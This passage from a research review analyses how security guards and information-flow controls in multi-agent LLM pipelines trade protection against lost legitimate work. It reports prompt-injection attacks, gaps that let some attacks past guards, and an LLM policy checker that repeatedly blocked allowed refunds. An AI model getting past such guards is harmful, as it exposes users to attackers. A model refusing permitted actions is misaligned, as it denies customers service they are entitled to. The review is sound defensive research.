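*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that returns a message such as "Missing required parameter user_id", lets the agent retry a set number of times, then permanently blocks the call and alerts a person. The message helps only if the agent has the missing value. In the redacted leave request, the retrieval agent would get an accurate message but could not act on it unless it could ask an earlier stage for the value.

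In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted such rejections in customer-service conversations at a simulated shop. A language model checked each action against the shop's policy and blocked at least one in 24.7% of benign conversations. Many of those blocks were justified, for example because the customer had not yet confirmed. But in 101 conversations (8.1%) the checker never approved an action that the policy allowed, and 100 of those conversations failed. In one of them, the customer's profile showed an approved refund, which is how the policy records a completed review. The checker accepted that the entry existed but demanded separate proof of the review, and it blocked the refund three times. The agent then transferred the customer to a person.

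A second guard, with fixed rules that the researchers derived from the same policy, blocked at least one action in 2.6% of benign conversations but never permanently blocked an authorised action. It doesn't read the conversation, so it misses violations that can be detected only from what the customer says.

### The arithmetic of a chain

For a single agent, the loss from blocks was b × (1 − r). A chain suffers a loss of this kind at every stage. Let qᵢ be the share of requests that stage i loses, and rᵢ the share of those that a retry, a later stage or a person recovers. The share of requests that the five stages complete is then

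S = (1 − q₁(1 − r₁)) × (1 − q₂(1 − r₂)) × … × (1 − q₅(1 − r₅))

If each of five stages loses 5% of requests and none recover, the chain completes 77.4% of them (0.95⁵). If half of the requests lost at each stage recover, it completes 88.1%. The checker that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested wrongly stopped about 8% of benign conversations, and these did not recover. Five such checkers in a row would let about 66% of benign conversations through if their errors were independent.

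In the formula, a 10% loss at the last stage has the same effect as a 10% loss at the first, so an early edit does more damage only if it makes q larger or r smaller. There are reasons to expect both. The earlier a filter removes a field, the more stages still need it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 requests need a personal record, that 25 of those also need a manager's approval, and that both steps look up the employee by number. Removing the number after gathering spoils 60 requests, removing it after retrieval spoils 25, and removing it after routing spoils none.

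Recovery also becomes harder as a request moves along the chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied pipelines in which each agent sees only the text its predecessor wrote. A check at the end reduced the share of false claims that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%, because earlier rewriting had destroyed the information needed to test them. The same problem affects a late check for a missing employee number, although the study covered invented facts rather than blocked requests.

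### One missing field at several stages

The formula assumes independence, meaning that whether a request fails at one stage is unrelated to whether it fails at another. The formula would be exact without this assumption if we measured each stage's loss only on requests that survived the earlier stages. Developers are more likely to test each stage separately and multiply the results, which gives an inaccurate estimate when stages share a cause of failure.

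Suppose a filter removes the employee number from 10% of requests, and retrieval, routing and reply all need it. Each stage completes 90% of requests when tested alone, so multiplying the three rates gives a predicted completion rate of 72.9% for the chain. The chain actually completes 90%, because the same requests fail at all three stages. If the developer changes retrieval and routing to work without the number, the same calculation predicts a gain of 17 points, but completion stays at 90% because the reply agent still fails on those requests. Restoring the number right after the filter would fix all three stages.

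Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also overestimate how often they succeed together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that depend on the same coin, where one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives 25%, but they never both succeed. Two security edits can conflict in the same way. If a filter rejects every message that contains an employee number, and a validator rejects every message without one, no request gets through.

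Measurements on long chains mostly show smaller losses than multiplication predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of 20 subtasks that call web services. The models' pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks. Shared causes probably explain only part of this, because few subtasks depended on earlier ones and a model could often skip some. Successful runs on the longest chains needed a median of only 14 calls. Still, the result is a good reason not to predict a pipeline's loss by multiplying rates from separate tests.

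### Two readings of the HR figures

Without the analyzer, the HR assistant's benign task success fell from 76.9% to 64.2%, a relative loss of 16.5%. A single edit that broke 16.5% of otherwise successful requests would produce this drop, whether it came early or at the last stage, where it could not cascade. A loss of about 3.5% at each of the five stages would also produce it, because 0.965⁵ is about 0.84.

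These can't be told apart from the published data, because Shukla and colleagues report only the final success rate, not results for individual stages. Their early-edit explanation is plausible, since the three kinds of failure above can all start early in a chain, but it remains an interpretation. The factor of 0.835 is also net of any requests that succeeded only under blanket hardening.

A fairly small experiment could settle the question. The researchers could start from the targeted version, add the blanket edits to one stage at a time, and rerun the same requests. If one early edit causes most of the loss, the version with that edit should lose about 16.5% of requests and the others almost none. If the loss is spread evenly across the stages, each version should lose about 3.5%. About 100 requests per version would probably be enough to distinguish these two cases.

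### Losses at ordinary handoffs

Agents lose information at handoffs even without security hardening. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates how much a system loses when it adds another layer of agents that summarise their findings for the layer above.

The estimate has two parts. For the first, He used the logs of 600 research tasks, in which an agent searches the web and then writes its next step. A search result counted as carried forward if that next step mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title. In the 550 cases where a search returned one result, the agent carried it forward 57.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.7% to 61.5%). When a search returned ten results, it carried forward about a third of them.

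The second part is the chance that an agent understands the brief another agent gives it. To estimate this, He used 1,012 logs of multi-agent runs in which annotators had marked whether the agents' work went off target. Because the marks apply to whole runs, He estimated the rate for a single brief from how failures rose with the number of handoffs, allowing for each framework's own failure rate. The estimate was 93.9%, so about one brief in sixteen is misunderstood. Multiplying 0.571 by 0.939 gives 0.536, so each added tier keeps about 54% of the findings, and three added tiers keep about 15%.

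He treats this loss as an upper bound for two reasons. Runs that go wrong tend to loop, and the extra handoffs make each handoff look riskier than it is. The calculation also counts a misunderstood brief as a total loss, although the agent usually returns something useful. The 57.1% is probably too low as well, because it counts results the agent didn't need as lost. The figure also comes from a single agent reading its own search results, and He assumes that a summary passed between agents loses about as much.

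This figure can be far from the task success rate. The unedited HR assistant has five agents and four handoffs, and compounding 0.536 over four handoffs gives about 8%, yet the assistant completed all its benign tasks. A leave request depends on a few fields, so losing most of the other details in a message does no harm.

Stripping data adds to these ordinary losses, partly because it removes the spare details that let agents recover from them. Suppose each handoff garbles the employee number in 6% of requests, but the next agent can identify the employee by name and department in two thirds of those cases. Each handoff then loses 2% of requests, and 92% get through four handoffs. If the developer strips names and departments but leaves the number, agents can no longer recover when the number is garbled. Each handoff then loses 6% of requests and 78% get through all four, a drop of 14 points,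 even though the filter never removes the employee number. Having a language model condense the messages, as Shukla and colleagues do, adds another step at which a needed detail can disappear.

Stripping also interferes with the most effective known repair for ordinary losses. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents that leave each other short notes, and found that most of the loss came from writing each note from the one before it. Writing each note from the full record, at the same length, recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models on the tasks where the loss was largest. Agents that receive only stripped messages cannot write their notes this way because they don't have the full record. The staff assistant could keep the full record in the personnel database and let each agent read the fields its permissions allow,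 which would also keep the record out of the messages.

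## Whether sequential pipelines lose more than other arrangements

Any multi-agent system can lose information when one agent hands off to another. In a sequential pipeline, later agents have no other source for a field that a message loses. Shukla and colleagues say this is why blanket edits hurt their HR assistant more than their other applications. Their figures give this explanation little support, and experiments that directly vary the arrangement have conflicting results, partly because they damage the messages in different ways.

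### The hardening figures by topology

The table shows how much lower each application's benign task success was under blanket edits than under targeted ones.

| Application | Arrangement | Framework | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate hiring | Not stated | CrewAI | 15.8 | 16.3% |
| Trip planner | Sequential, three agents | LangGraph | 13.6 | 13.6% |
| HR assistant | Sequential, five agents | CrewAI | 12.7 | 16.5% |
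| Email responder | Hierarchical, five agents | CrewAI | 12.0 | 12.0% |
| Network monitor | One agent finds faults, another fixes them | LangGraph | 8.3 | 9.1% |

The HR assistant had the third-largest loss in points. Its relative loss was the largest, at 16.5% against 16.3% for the next-largest, but only because it started from a lower score. The fairest comparison is with the email responder, which has the same framework, model (GPT-4o) and number of agents, but a hierarchical arrangement. The HR assistant lost 12.7 points and the email responder lost 12.0. Distinguishing losses that close with reasonable confidence would take about 35,000 requests per application.

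The claim that sequential pipelines lose more has stronger support if we count the total loss from the unedited version, which was 35.8 points for the HR assistant and 18.7 for the hiring application, the next worst. But targeted hardening alone accounted for 23.1 of the HR assistant's lost points, while the sequential trip planner lost none from it. The HR assistant's need for sensitive records explains that difference better than sequence does.

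Shukla and colleagues also ran all five applications with a modified version of FIDES, a defence that labels data and blocks forbidden flows. With this defence, the hierarchical email responder and the hiring application completed none of their benign tasks, while the sequential HR assistant completed 38.5% and the sequential trip planner 80.0%. If sequence were the main problem, the email responder should have done better than the HR assistant and the trip planner. All three CrewAI applications did worse than the two LangGraph ones, so a poor fit between the modified FIDES and CrewAI explains the results at least as well as topology does.

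The applications differ in task, framework and size, and the hiring application also uses a different model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of sequence.

### The same fault in three arrangements

Zhou and colleagues gave the same 100 tasks to three arrangements of agents, damaged the same message in each, and matched the runs by task and model. The tasks came from an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, software repositories and a simulated company. Each of three models attempted every combination three times.

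In all three arrangements, a worker agent does the task with tools. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs the worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The "flat" arrangement adds a direct link to this chain from the worker to the decision agent. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence, and makes the final decision.

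The researchers intercepted messages at three handoffs: the request to the worker, the tool result, and the evidence that the worker passes on. They dropped, shortened, altered or delayed a message, or replaced it with an out-of-date one. After such a fault, the sequential arrangement completed 3.3% of tasks, the hierarchical one 3.2% and the flat one 53.0%. Of the tasks that the same agents had solved with intact messages, the sequential and hierarchical arrangements failed about 97%, and the flat one failed 36.8% to 61.6%, depending on the model. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

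The gap of 50 points depends heavily on where the faults struck. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment hit the evidence handoff, the only place where the flat arrangement has a second route. For faults there, the flat arrangement beat the sequential one by 66.5 points when the message was lost and by 42.3 when its content was altered. When the fault hit the request or the tool result, the three arrangements finished within 0.7 points of one another, because both flat routes then depended on the same damaged information. Zhou and colleagues also ran a set of five conditions in which three of the faults came early. The differences they report for that set average to a lead of about 22 points for the flat arrangement.

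The hierarchical arrangement did as badly as the chain because it too has only one route for the evidence. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than "sequential pipelines lose most", namely that a system is fragile wherever a message has only one route, whatever the shape of the rest of the system.

These were communication faults, not security edits. Nobody attacked the agents, so the study has no attack success rate to compare with the lost work. A fault also normally affects one message, whereas a filter stays in place and strips content from every message.

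### Early faults and late faults

On the administration tasks, agents often recovered from an early fault but never recovered from a late one without a second route. The table gives results for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on tasks the agents had solved with intact messages.

| Arrangement | Request lost | Tool result lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
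| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The worker on these tasks calls tools in a loop to look up one page after another, so it could often look again when a tool result went missing. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 runs with a missing tool result in the sequential and hierarchical arrangements. In 82 of them, a later tool result contained a new table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The evidence handoff comes after the loop has ended. The worker did not call a tool again in any of the 110 matching runs, and no agent went back for the information, although it still existed.

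Recovery depended on that loop. On the forum, software and company tasks, no run in any arrangement succeeded after losing a request or a tool result, and the researchers found no later step that fetched the information again.

Shukla and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the HR assistant's losses to an *early* edit. The two accounts are compatible because a filter stays in place. A worker that looks again after a random fault gets an intact message, but one that looks again after a filter has stripped the message gets another stripped copy. Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this on one group of tasks, with 18 runs per cell. They let agents check the evidence and fetch it again if it was faulty, then extended the fault to more of the messages.

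| Where the evidence was corrupted | Sequential, with checking | Flat, with checking |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| First handoff and every resend | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Every route | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The middle row resembles a filter on one handoff, and the bottom row resembles blanket hardening, with the same filter on every handoff. If the analogy holds, a sequential pipeline would lose more than other arrangements from one badly placed filter, because it has no second route around it. It would lose about as much as they do from blanket hardening, because the second route would be filtered too.

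### Messages with a part missing

A filter removes a field from a message more often than it removes the whole message, which is rare. Agents were worst at noticing when part of a message was missing. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent when the system continues without an immediate rejection and only later fails the task. Among failures with full records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% for messages with part of their content missing, 26.3% for altered content, 2.3% for a lost request, and zero for lost or late evidence.

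When evidence fails to arrive, the next step has no input and the software registers a gap or a timeout. But a shortened message still has the right format, so the next agent reads it and continues. In one forum task, the verifier approved evidence that was missing three required fields.

The second route did little against this fault. In the flat arrangement, the direct link carried the complete evidence to the decision agent, but that is not enough if no agent notices that it needs it. Shortened messages still caused 97.7% of forum runs and every software and company run to fail. Silent failures made up 17.6% of all runs in the sequential arrangement and 16.6% in the flat one.

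Part of this result comes from the scoring, though. In the forum example, Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the evidence behind the answer was incomplete, even though the answer was correct. That standard makes sense for an auditor, but an employee who asks for her leave balance would be satisfied with the right number. The failure rates for shortened messages therefore probably overstate what such a user would lose.

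### What happens when the information is wrong

Several studies add a false statement, rather than removing a true one as Zhou and colleagues mostly did, and some of them find that chains do best. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected six GPT-3.5 agents in patterns ranging from a chain to a network linking every agent to every other. They took 500 general-knowledge questions that the system answered correctly, forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and measured how often the final answer flipped. The effect was up to 19% weaker in the chain than in the full network. The measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in raw flips was probably larger.

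They then ran the reverse test, giving one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the system had got wrong and measuring how often the system adopted it. The chain adopted it least often, and the effect was 10.5% stronger in the full network. Accuracy on ordinary questions was highest with a moderate number of links. Every agent in this set-up saw the original question, so none lacked the information needed to start.

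Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a plausible but outdated notice and tracked its spread through six popular agent frameworks. In chains, the error advanced one stage at a time, while in frameworks where all agents read a shared conversation, it reached nearly all of them within three steps. It eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and 89.2% of agents in the sixth, which was a chain. The error's starting point mattered most in star-shaped systems, where a central agent directs the others. An error planted in the central agent reached every agent, but one planted in an outer agent reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in another.

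A hierarchy is thus very robust or very fragile depending on which agent goes wrong. The effect of a security edit should likewise depend on which agent receives it. If a rule makes one outer agent refuse, the system loses only that agent's contribution, but the same rule on the supervisor can block all of the work.

Huang and colleagues got the opposite ranking for chains. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems and measured how far performance fell on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. It fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones (where agents talk to one another as equals) and 23.7% in linear ones. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the top agent seeing several agents' answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor had one worker and so saw only one answer, which would explain why their hierarchy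 did so badly.

The ranking has weaknesses. The systems differ in much more than topology, and all of them ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Two of the six, neither of them hierarchical, ran only on programming, the task where performance fell most, so the mix of tasks may have widened the gap. The paper's conclusion also lists hierarchical drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, which do not match the 5.5%.

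In the same study, a faulty product manager near the start of MetaGPT, a linear system, left a programming score of 22.0, while a faulty programmer further along left 26.8. This modestly supports the view that early damage does more harm. Linear systems can also be made more resilient. In another one, a faulty programmer cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, but the score rose back to 75.0 when Huang and colleagues allowed agents to challenge what they received and added an inspector that corrected messages.

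*MESA* (2026) also finds chains the most vulnerable arrangement in some settings. It measures how often an attack succeeds when the attacker corrupts a single channel between two agents. In a customer-service task, the rate was about 35% for a chain and 10% for a mesh, in which each agent is connected to every other. In a debate task, the rate reached only 7%. The paper attributes the difference between tasks to how information is distributed. The customer-service agents each hold some of the facts needed for the decision, so one corrupted channel can mislead the supervisor, whereas all the debaters can see the question. The staff assistant is closer to the customer-service case, since only the retrieval agent sees the leave balance.

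The ranking of arrangements can change between benchmarks, even within one paper. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) arranged the same specialist roles as a star, a chain and a mesh. On a test of browser agents, the star completed the largest share of harmful tasks (31.0%, against 16.0% for the chain and 7.0% for the mesh). On a second benchmark the chain was worst, at 42.5%, more than twice the rate of either of the others. Without any hardening, the star and the chain completed 95% to 98% of the benign tasks on the first benchmark, which the paper contrasts with the mesh's rate, and all three completed 54% to 56% on the second. The unhardened chain therefore did about as much legitimate work as the star on both benchmarks.

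Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, offer a reason why no ranking holds up. They model the change in a system's final output as

ŷ = C T B z

Here z is the size of the error, B records which agents receive it, T describes how the agents and the links between them pass it on, and C records whose output counts as the answer. Topology appears only in T, so two systems with the same links can respond differently if the error enters at different agents or if different agents give the answer.

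Their experiments on six workflows, including a sequential one, show how much B matters. When a factual error reached one agent, accuracy on questions that draw on several documents fell by about 2 to 4 points on average, compared with 16 to 27 points when the same error was in material that every agent read. A developer can turn a local edit into a shared one with a small change in wording, for example by putting a rule in a template that all the agents use.

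### Missing information and wrong information

Extra links between agents may spread wrong information but restore missing information, which would explain much of the disagreement. Security restrictions mostly cause missing information. Hardening would then hurt a chain most, because it has the fewest links, even where a chain is best at resisting false claims. This is an inference from experiments that measured other things, and none of them tested security edits.

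The arithmetic behind it is the same for true and false statements. Suppose each of k neighbours independently passes a statement on with probability p. The chance that an agent receives it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is one half, the chance that a statement spreads to an agent is 50% with one neighbour, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. Extra neighbours therefore help pass on useful information such as the employee's number, but they also help false statements spread. Xie and colleagues use this formula for the spread of errors, and it fits the step-by-step growth they observed in chains.

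Shen and colleagues' paired tests agree with the inference most directly, because the chain was the worst at passing on a right answer and the best at containing a wrong one. In another experiment that fits, Yu and colleagues replaced an agent's instructions so that it returned only a notice that its answer was unavailable, which is close to what an over-restricted agent does. Accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.17, a much larger loss than the 2 to 4 points from a factual error at one agent, although some runs disabled two agents. Restoring the original instructions of one well-chosen agent brought accuracy back to 0.31.

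Extra links sometimes help even when information is wrong rather than missing. The flat arrangement gained 42.3 points when Zhou and colleagues altered the evidence. The mesh in *MESA* and Huang and colleagues' hierarchies also resisted false information better than chains did. In these cases, a correct version survived elsewhere and the extra link delivered it. Shen and colleagues' agents could consult only one another's opinions, so extra links mainly spread the wrong answer to more agents.

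A better inference is that an extra link helps when it carries information that has not passed through the damaged point, and harms when it carries the same damaged information. In hardening, a second route therefore helps if the developer has filtered one handoff by mistake, but not if the filter sits at the source or on every link.

Missing information can also become wrong information as a request moves through the pipeline. The missing employee number, for example, led to a false statement that the employee had no leave on file. If the other agents had been reading the same conversation, they would have received the false statement too.

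A second route restores a stripped field by carrying it past the filter. This doesn't weaken security if the field is harmless, such as the employee's own number on its way to the database tool. But if the field is a bonus figure, the route is a new path for sensitive data, and the developer has regained utility by undoing the protection. Rearranging the agents therefore preserves security only where the field didn't need to be stripped, and in that case it is simpler to stop stripping it.

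### Blocking guards in three arrangements

Xie and colleagues report some of the few figures on how a blocking defence performs across topologies, and the figures go against the hypothesis that chains lose more. The researchers ran two existing guards in one chain, one star and one mesh framework while an attacker inserted a false claim directly. The first guard, AGrail, checks each message before other agents can read it. The second, a control-flow guard, checks each transfer of work and tries another permitted route if it rejects one. The score is the share of tasks whose output is both usable and free of the false claim.

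| Defence | Chain (MetaGPT) | Star (LangGraph) | Mesh (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGrail | 40.8% | 44.2% | 8.3% |
| Control-flow guard | 53.3% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| Xie and colleagues' filter, strict setting | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |

The mesh did worst with both guards. With AGrail, only 8.3% of its tasks ended in a usable output, even though none of its outputs contained the false claim, so infection was not the cause. A likely explanation is that a guard which inspects every message has more chances to interrupt a system whose agents all talk to each other.

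The bottom row shows that the arrangement itself did not make the tasks fail. Xie and colleagues' filter splits each message into single claims, blocks only those that contradict what the system has already confirmed, and returns them with the evidence so that the sender can rewrite the message. With this filter, the differences between topologies almost disappear. The comparison covers only one framework per topology, and all the runs were under attack, so it is weak evidence about meshes in general. Frameworks with the same topology can behave very differently. LangGraph and CrewAI are both stars, but when attacks disguised the false claim as company policy, LangGraph adopted it in every run and CrewAI in 31.7% to 51.7% of runs.

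### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers would have to hold the task, the model and the edit fixed, and vary the topology and the position of the edit, to determine whether sequence itself increases the utility loss. They could use the staff assistant, keeping its five agents' roles, prompts and tools the same in four arrangements: the plain chain, the chain with a direct link from the gathering agent to the retrieval agent, a supervisor with workers, and a shared conversation that all five agents read.

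The edit would be a filter that removes employee numbers from agents' outgoing messages. It would cover each of the first four agents in turn, then all the agents, then none, which makes 24 combinations of filter placement and arrangement. Running 250 requests per combination would be enough to detect a difference of about 10 points in most cases. That comes to 6,000 runs, about a fifth as many as Zhou and colleagues carried out. Each arrangement has to be scored against its own unfiltered version, since some may do better without the filter. Repeating the requests with a planted instruction would double the number of runs and show whether the direct link lets an attacker get around the filter.

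The competing explanations predict different results:

- If sequence itself is the problem, the chain loses more than the others wherever the filter sits, including when it covers every agent.
- If the number of independent routes is what counts, the chain loses more from a filter on one agent, and all the arrangements lose about the same when the filter covers everyone.
- If an early restriction does the most damage, as Shukla and colleagues propose, the chain's loss shrinks as the filter moves towards the end.
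- If extra messages mean extra blocks, as the guard figures suggest, the shared conversation loses most under blanket filtering.

A second edit, such as a validator that rejects unusual employee numbers, would be worth adding because it produces an explicit refusal, whereas the filter leaves a gap without any notice. The researchers should also log whether the assistant gave a false answer, said it could not help or asked the employee for the number, since a single success rate would hide those differences.

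*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has the closest existing design. It measures the enforcement cost and utility loss of information-flow control in a mesh, a star, a ring and a hierarchy. Its tasks are random graphs of tool calls that depend on one another, with the calls spread evenly among the agents, and any agent's call can bring sensitive data into the system. It does not include a plain chain. The ring is similar, but its last agent connects back to the first, so information can circulate again, which the staff assistant does not allow.

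Zhou and colleagues have published their software, which intercepts messages at each handoff and already runs the same chain with and without a second route. Replacing their random faults with a redaction filter would be a low-effort way to start.

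## Whether targeted hardening keeps its protection

One security advantage of blanket hardening is that developers don't have to work out in advance where an attack could do harm, as they do with targeted hardening. Marking a harmless tool as dangerous makes the agent less useful without making it safer, and overlooking a dangerous tool lets an attacker use it freely. Shukla and colleagues found that targeted edits stopped more attacks than blanket edits, but their attack generator did not target paths that the analyzer had missed.

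The zero attack success they report for four applications has another weakness, because their pipeline keeps editing until its own attacks fail or it runs out of rounds. This pushes the score towards zero by design, and they describe no separate attacks held back for a final test.

### Marking too few tools and marking too many

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) varied the marking directly in *AgenTRIM*. Their system of the same name sits between an agent and its tools. Before deployment, it lists the tools and marks those that change something as high-risk and those that only read as low-risk. At each step the agent may use any low-risk tool, but if it asks for a high-risk tool, it gets only that one. If it asks for both kinds at once, it has to do the reading first. A second language model checks each high-risk call against a short summary of the task so far and can reject it.

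On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgenTRIM cut attack success from 24.3% to 2.3%, while benign task success rose from 71.1% to 77.1%. When Betser and colleagues marked every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks, and when they marked every tool low-risk, attack success rose sharply. Swapping the two labels worsened both attack success and utility, so choosing the labels well clearly helps. But as they gradually raised the share of high-risk tools, both attack success and utility fell. Their default marking is near the point where further protection starts to reduce utility much more.

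The rise in benign task success probably comes from the summary, not the protection. The summary helps the agent stop repeating the same call, and utility dropped significantly when Betser and colleagues removed it. A fairer baseline would be an unprotected agent with the same summary, which their ablations don't include.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded tried to make the agent open a link the attacker chose. AgenTRIM never checks these calls because it marks the web tool, which only reads pages, as low-risk. Attacks of this kind succeeded in about half of 21 cases, while only three to five other attacks succeeded in the remaining 600 or so. Shavit's audit had the same gap when it exempted the web tool. Marking the tool high-risk would probably close the gap, but every legitimate request that needs a web page would then have to pass the check.

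Some paths are harder to mark because no sensitive record moves along them. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who alters a handoff but keeps its format can get past their checks. In their trip planner, a changed booking link could send the traveller to a false site even though every field is present and no private data has leaked yet. All four attack types in their results are requests or instructions in words, so the trip planner's score of zero probably doesn't cover this case.

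The software can also lose track of a path between sessions. Suppose the staff assistant saves a note containing a bonus figure, and a different request retrieves the note three days later. If the software doesn't store the label with the note, the figure comes back unmarked. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes a case like this in a benchmark of 400 scenarios. The paper's auditing tool had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real flows found, and a perfect tool scores 1.

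The baseline flagged any run in which a web page fed into a report, even if nothing sensitive had passed between them. It missed the flow through the saved note and a case in which planted text changed which tool the agent called. FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it should catch the changed tool call, because it labels everything the planning model has read. The baseline therefore seems to be a simplified version, and the score is better evidence about tracking known tool paths than about FIDES. Cai and colleagues' tool audits logs after the run, so it can report a leak but not stop it.

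Marking too much usually starts with the language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody can yet track labels reliably through a model, so the model's output has to carry the labels of everything it read. Labels can spread until every agent in the staff assistant carries them, and targeted hardening then becomes blanket hardening.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* simulates this spread without running a language model. Each simulated task has 20 tool calls, some of which bring in sensitive data, and an agent that receives such data keeps the label for the rest of the task. The paper measures loss as the share of calls that introduce the label or run under it, since a policy might block those. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, a star arrangement lost about 5 percentage points more than an ideal one,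 where each agent talks directly to the agents it depends on. A hierarchy lost about 4 points more than the ideal and a ring about 3, while a mesh matched it.

Sparse arrangements did worse because a message that travels through an intermediate agent labels that agent too. Concentrating the sensitive tools on a few agents reduced the loss, which is a good reason to let only one agent open bonus records. But no arrangement eliminated the loss, and the paper concludes that systems also need a safe way to lower a label. The measure counts calls that a policy might block, so it doesn't show how many tasks would fail.

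Tracking labels more finely is the other remedy, but it can miss real flows. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs actually flowed into a tool call and keeps only their labels. With an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, the method removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, but in 3.9% of episodes it also dropped labels that should have stayed. None of the 34 attack calls got past a FIDES-style policy, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

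### The comparison with a modified FIDES

Shukla and colleagues also compared their pipeline with a modified version of FIDES. The table shows benign task success and the share of outputs with no support in the data, which they call hallucination.

| Application | Benign success, FIDES | Benign success, targeted | Unsupported outputs, FIDES | Unsupported outputs, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 0% | 100% | 100.0% | 0% |
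| HR assistant | 38.5% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Candidate hiring | 0% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 4.8% |
| Network monitoring | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Trip planner | 80.0% | 100% | 100.0% | 7.2% |

Targeted hardening did better in all five applications, but much of the gap may come from how Shukla and colleagues set up FIDES. They don't say what "modified" means, which tools required trusted data, whether the agents could still keep data in hidden variables to avoid its labels, or whether anyone could approve a blocked call.

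The two zeros suggest that the policy didn't fit the applications. The email responder reads messages from strangers and replies to them. FIDES would block every reply if the labels didn't allow the stranger to read it. The hiring application has a similar problem because it reads candidates' documents before scheduling interviews. By contrast, GPT-4o with FIDES still completed about half of AgentDojo's tasks when Kolluri and colleagues ran it with nobody to approve blocked calls.

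The comparison also gives no attack success rate for FIDES, only its utility loss in each application. A strict policy might have stopped attacks that targeted hardening let through, such as those that still worked 7.4% of the time against the network monitor.

Shukla and colleagues argue that an overly strict defence leads agents to invent answers instead of taking unsafe actions. This is plausible, but the FIDES column for unsupported outputs is probably a mistake. Its five figures (100.0, 76.9, 97.1, 91.0 and 100.0) match the targeted pipeline's benign task success in the ablation study, application by application. They also fit badly with the other columns, since the network monitor would have completed 90% of its tasks correctly while inventing 91% of its outputs.

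The figures for targeted hardening are more believable, and they are unfavorable. The trip planner completed every benign task, yet 7.2% of its outputs had no support, so the test for task success must have accepted some invented content. Shukla and colleagues give no hallucination rate for the unedited applications, so we can't tell how much of the unsupported output the hardening caused.

The HR assistant is the clearest example of targeted hardening still reducing utility. It lost 23.1 points with correctly targeted edits, and almost a quarter of its outputs were unsupported. Its percentages in this comparison match 5, 10 and 3 out of 13, so Shukla and colleagues may have used 13 requests. If they did, a gap as large as the one between 38.5% and 76.9% would arise by chance about one time in nine.

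### The AgentDojo result

Shukla and colleagues then ran their pipeline on AgentDojo against the benchmark's standard attack and compared it with "AgentDojo's default built-in defense". AgentDojo has several built-in defences, and they don't say which one they used. Utility under attack was 72.2% with targeted hardening and 37.0% with the built-in defence. The share of attacks that failed, which they call security, was 74.1% with targeted hardening and 66.7% with the built-in defence.

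Shukla and colleagues describe the full benchmark of 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, but their percentages fit a much smaller test. They don't report a smaller test, so this is inferred from the arithmetic. For example, the office suite's figures are all multiples of 1/12, and the travel agency's are all multiples of 1/14. Counts are in brackets.

| Setting | Implied cases | Utility under attack, built-in | Utility under attack, targeted | Security, built-in | Security, targeted |
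|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 12 | 16.7% (2) | 66.7% (8) | 58.3% (7) | 75.0% (9) |
| Travel | 14 | 28.6% (4) | 71.4% (10) | 28.6% (4) | 64.3% (9) |
| Slack | 10 | 50.0% (5) | 90.0% (9) | 100.0% (10) | 80.0% (8) |
| Banking | 18 | 50.0% (9) | 66.7% (12) | 77.8% (14) | 77.8% (14) |
| All | 54 | 37.0% (20) | 72.2% (39) | 66.7% (35) | 74.1% (40) |

The counts add up to 54, and three of the four overall percentages match them. The fourth, security with the built-in defence, should be 64.8% instead of 66.7%. AgentDojo has 6 attacker goals in the office suite, 7 in travel, 5 in Slack and 9 in banking, so two user tasks per setting would explain the sizes of 12, 14, 10 and 18 cases.

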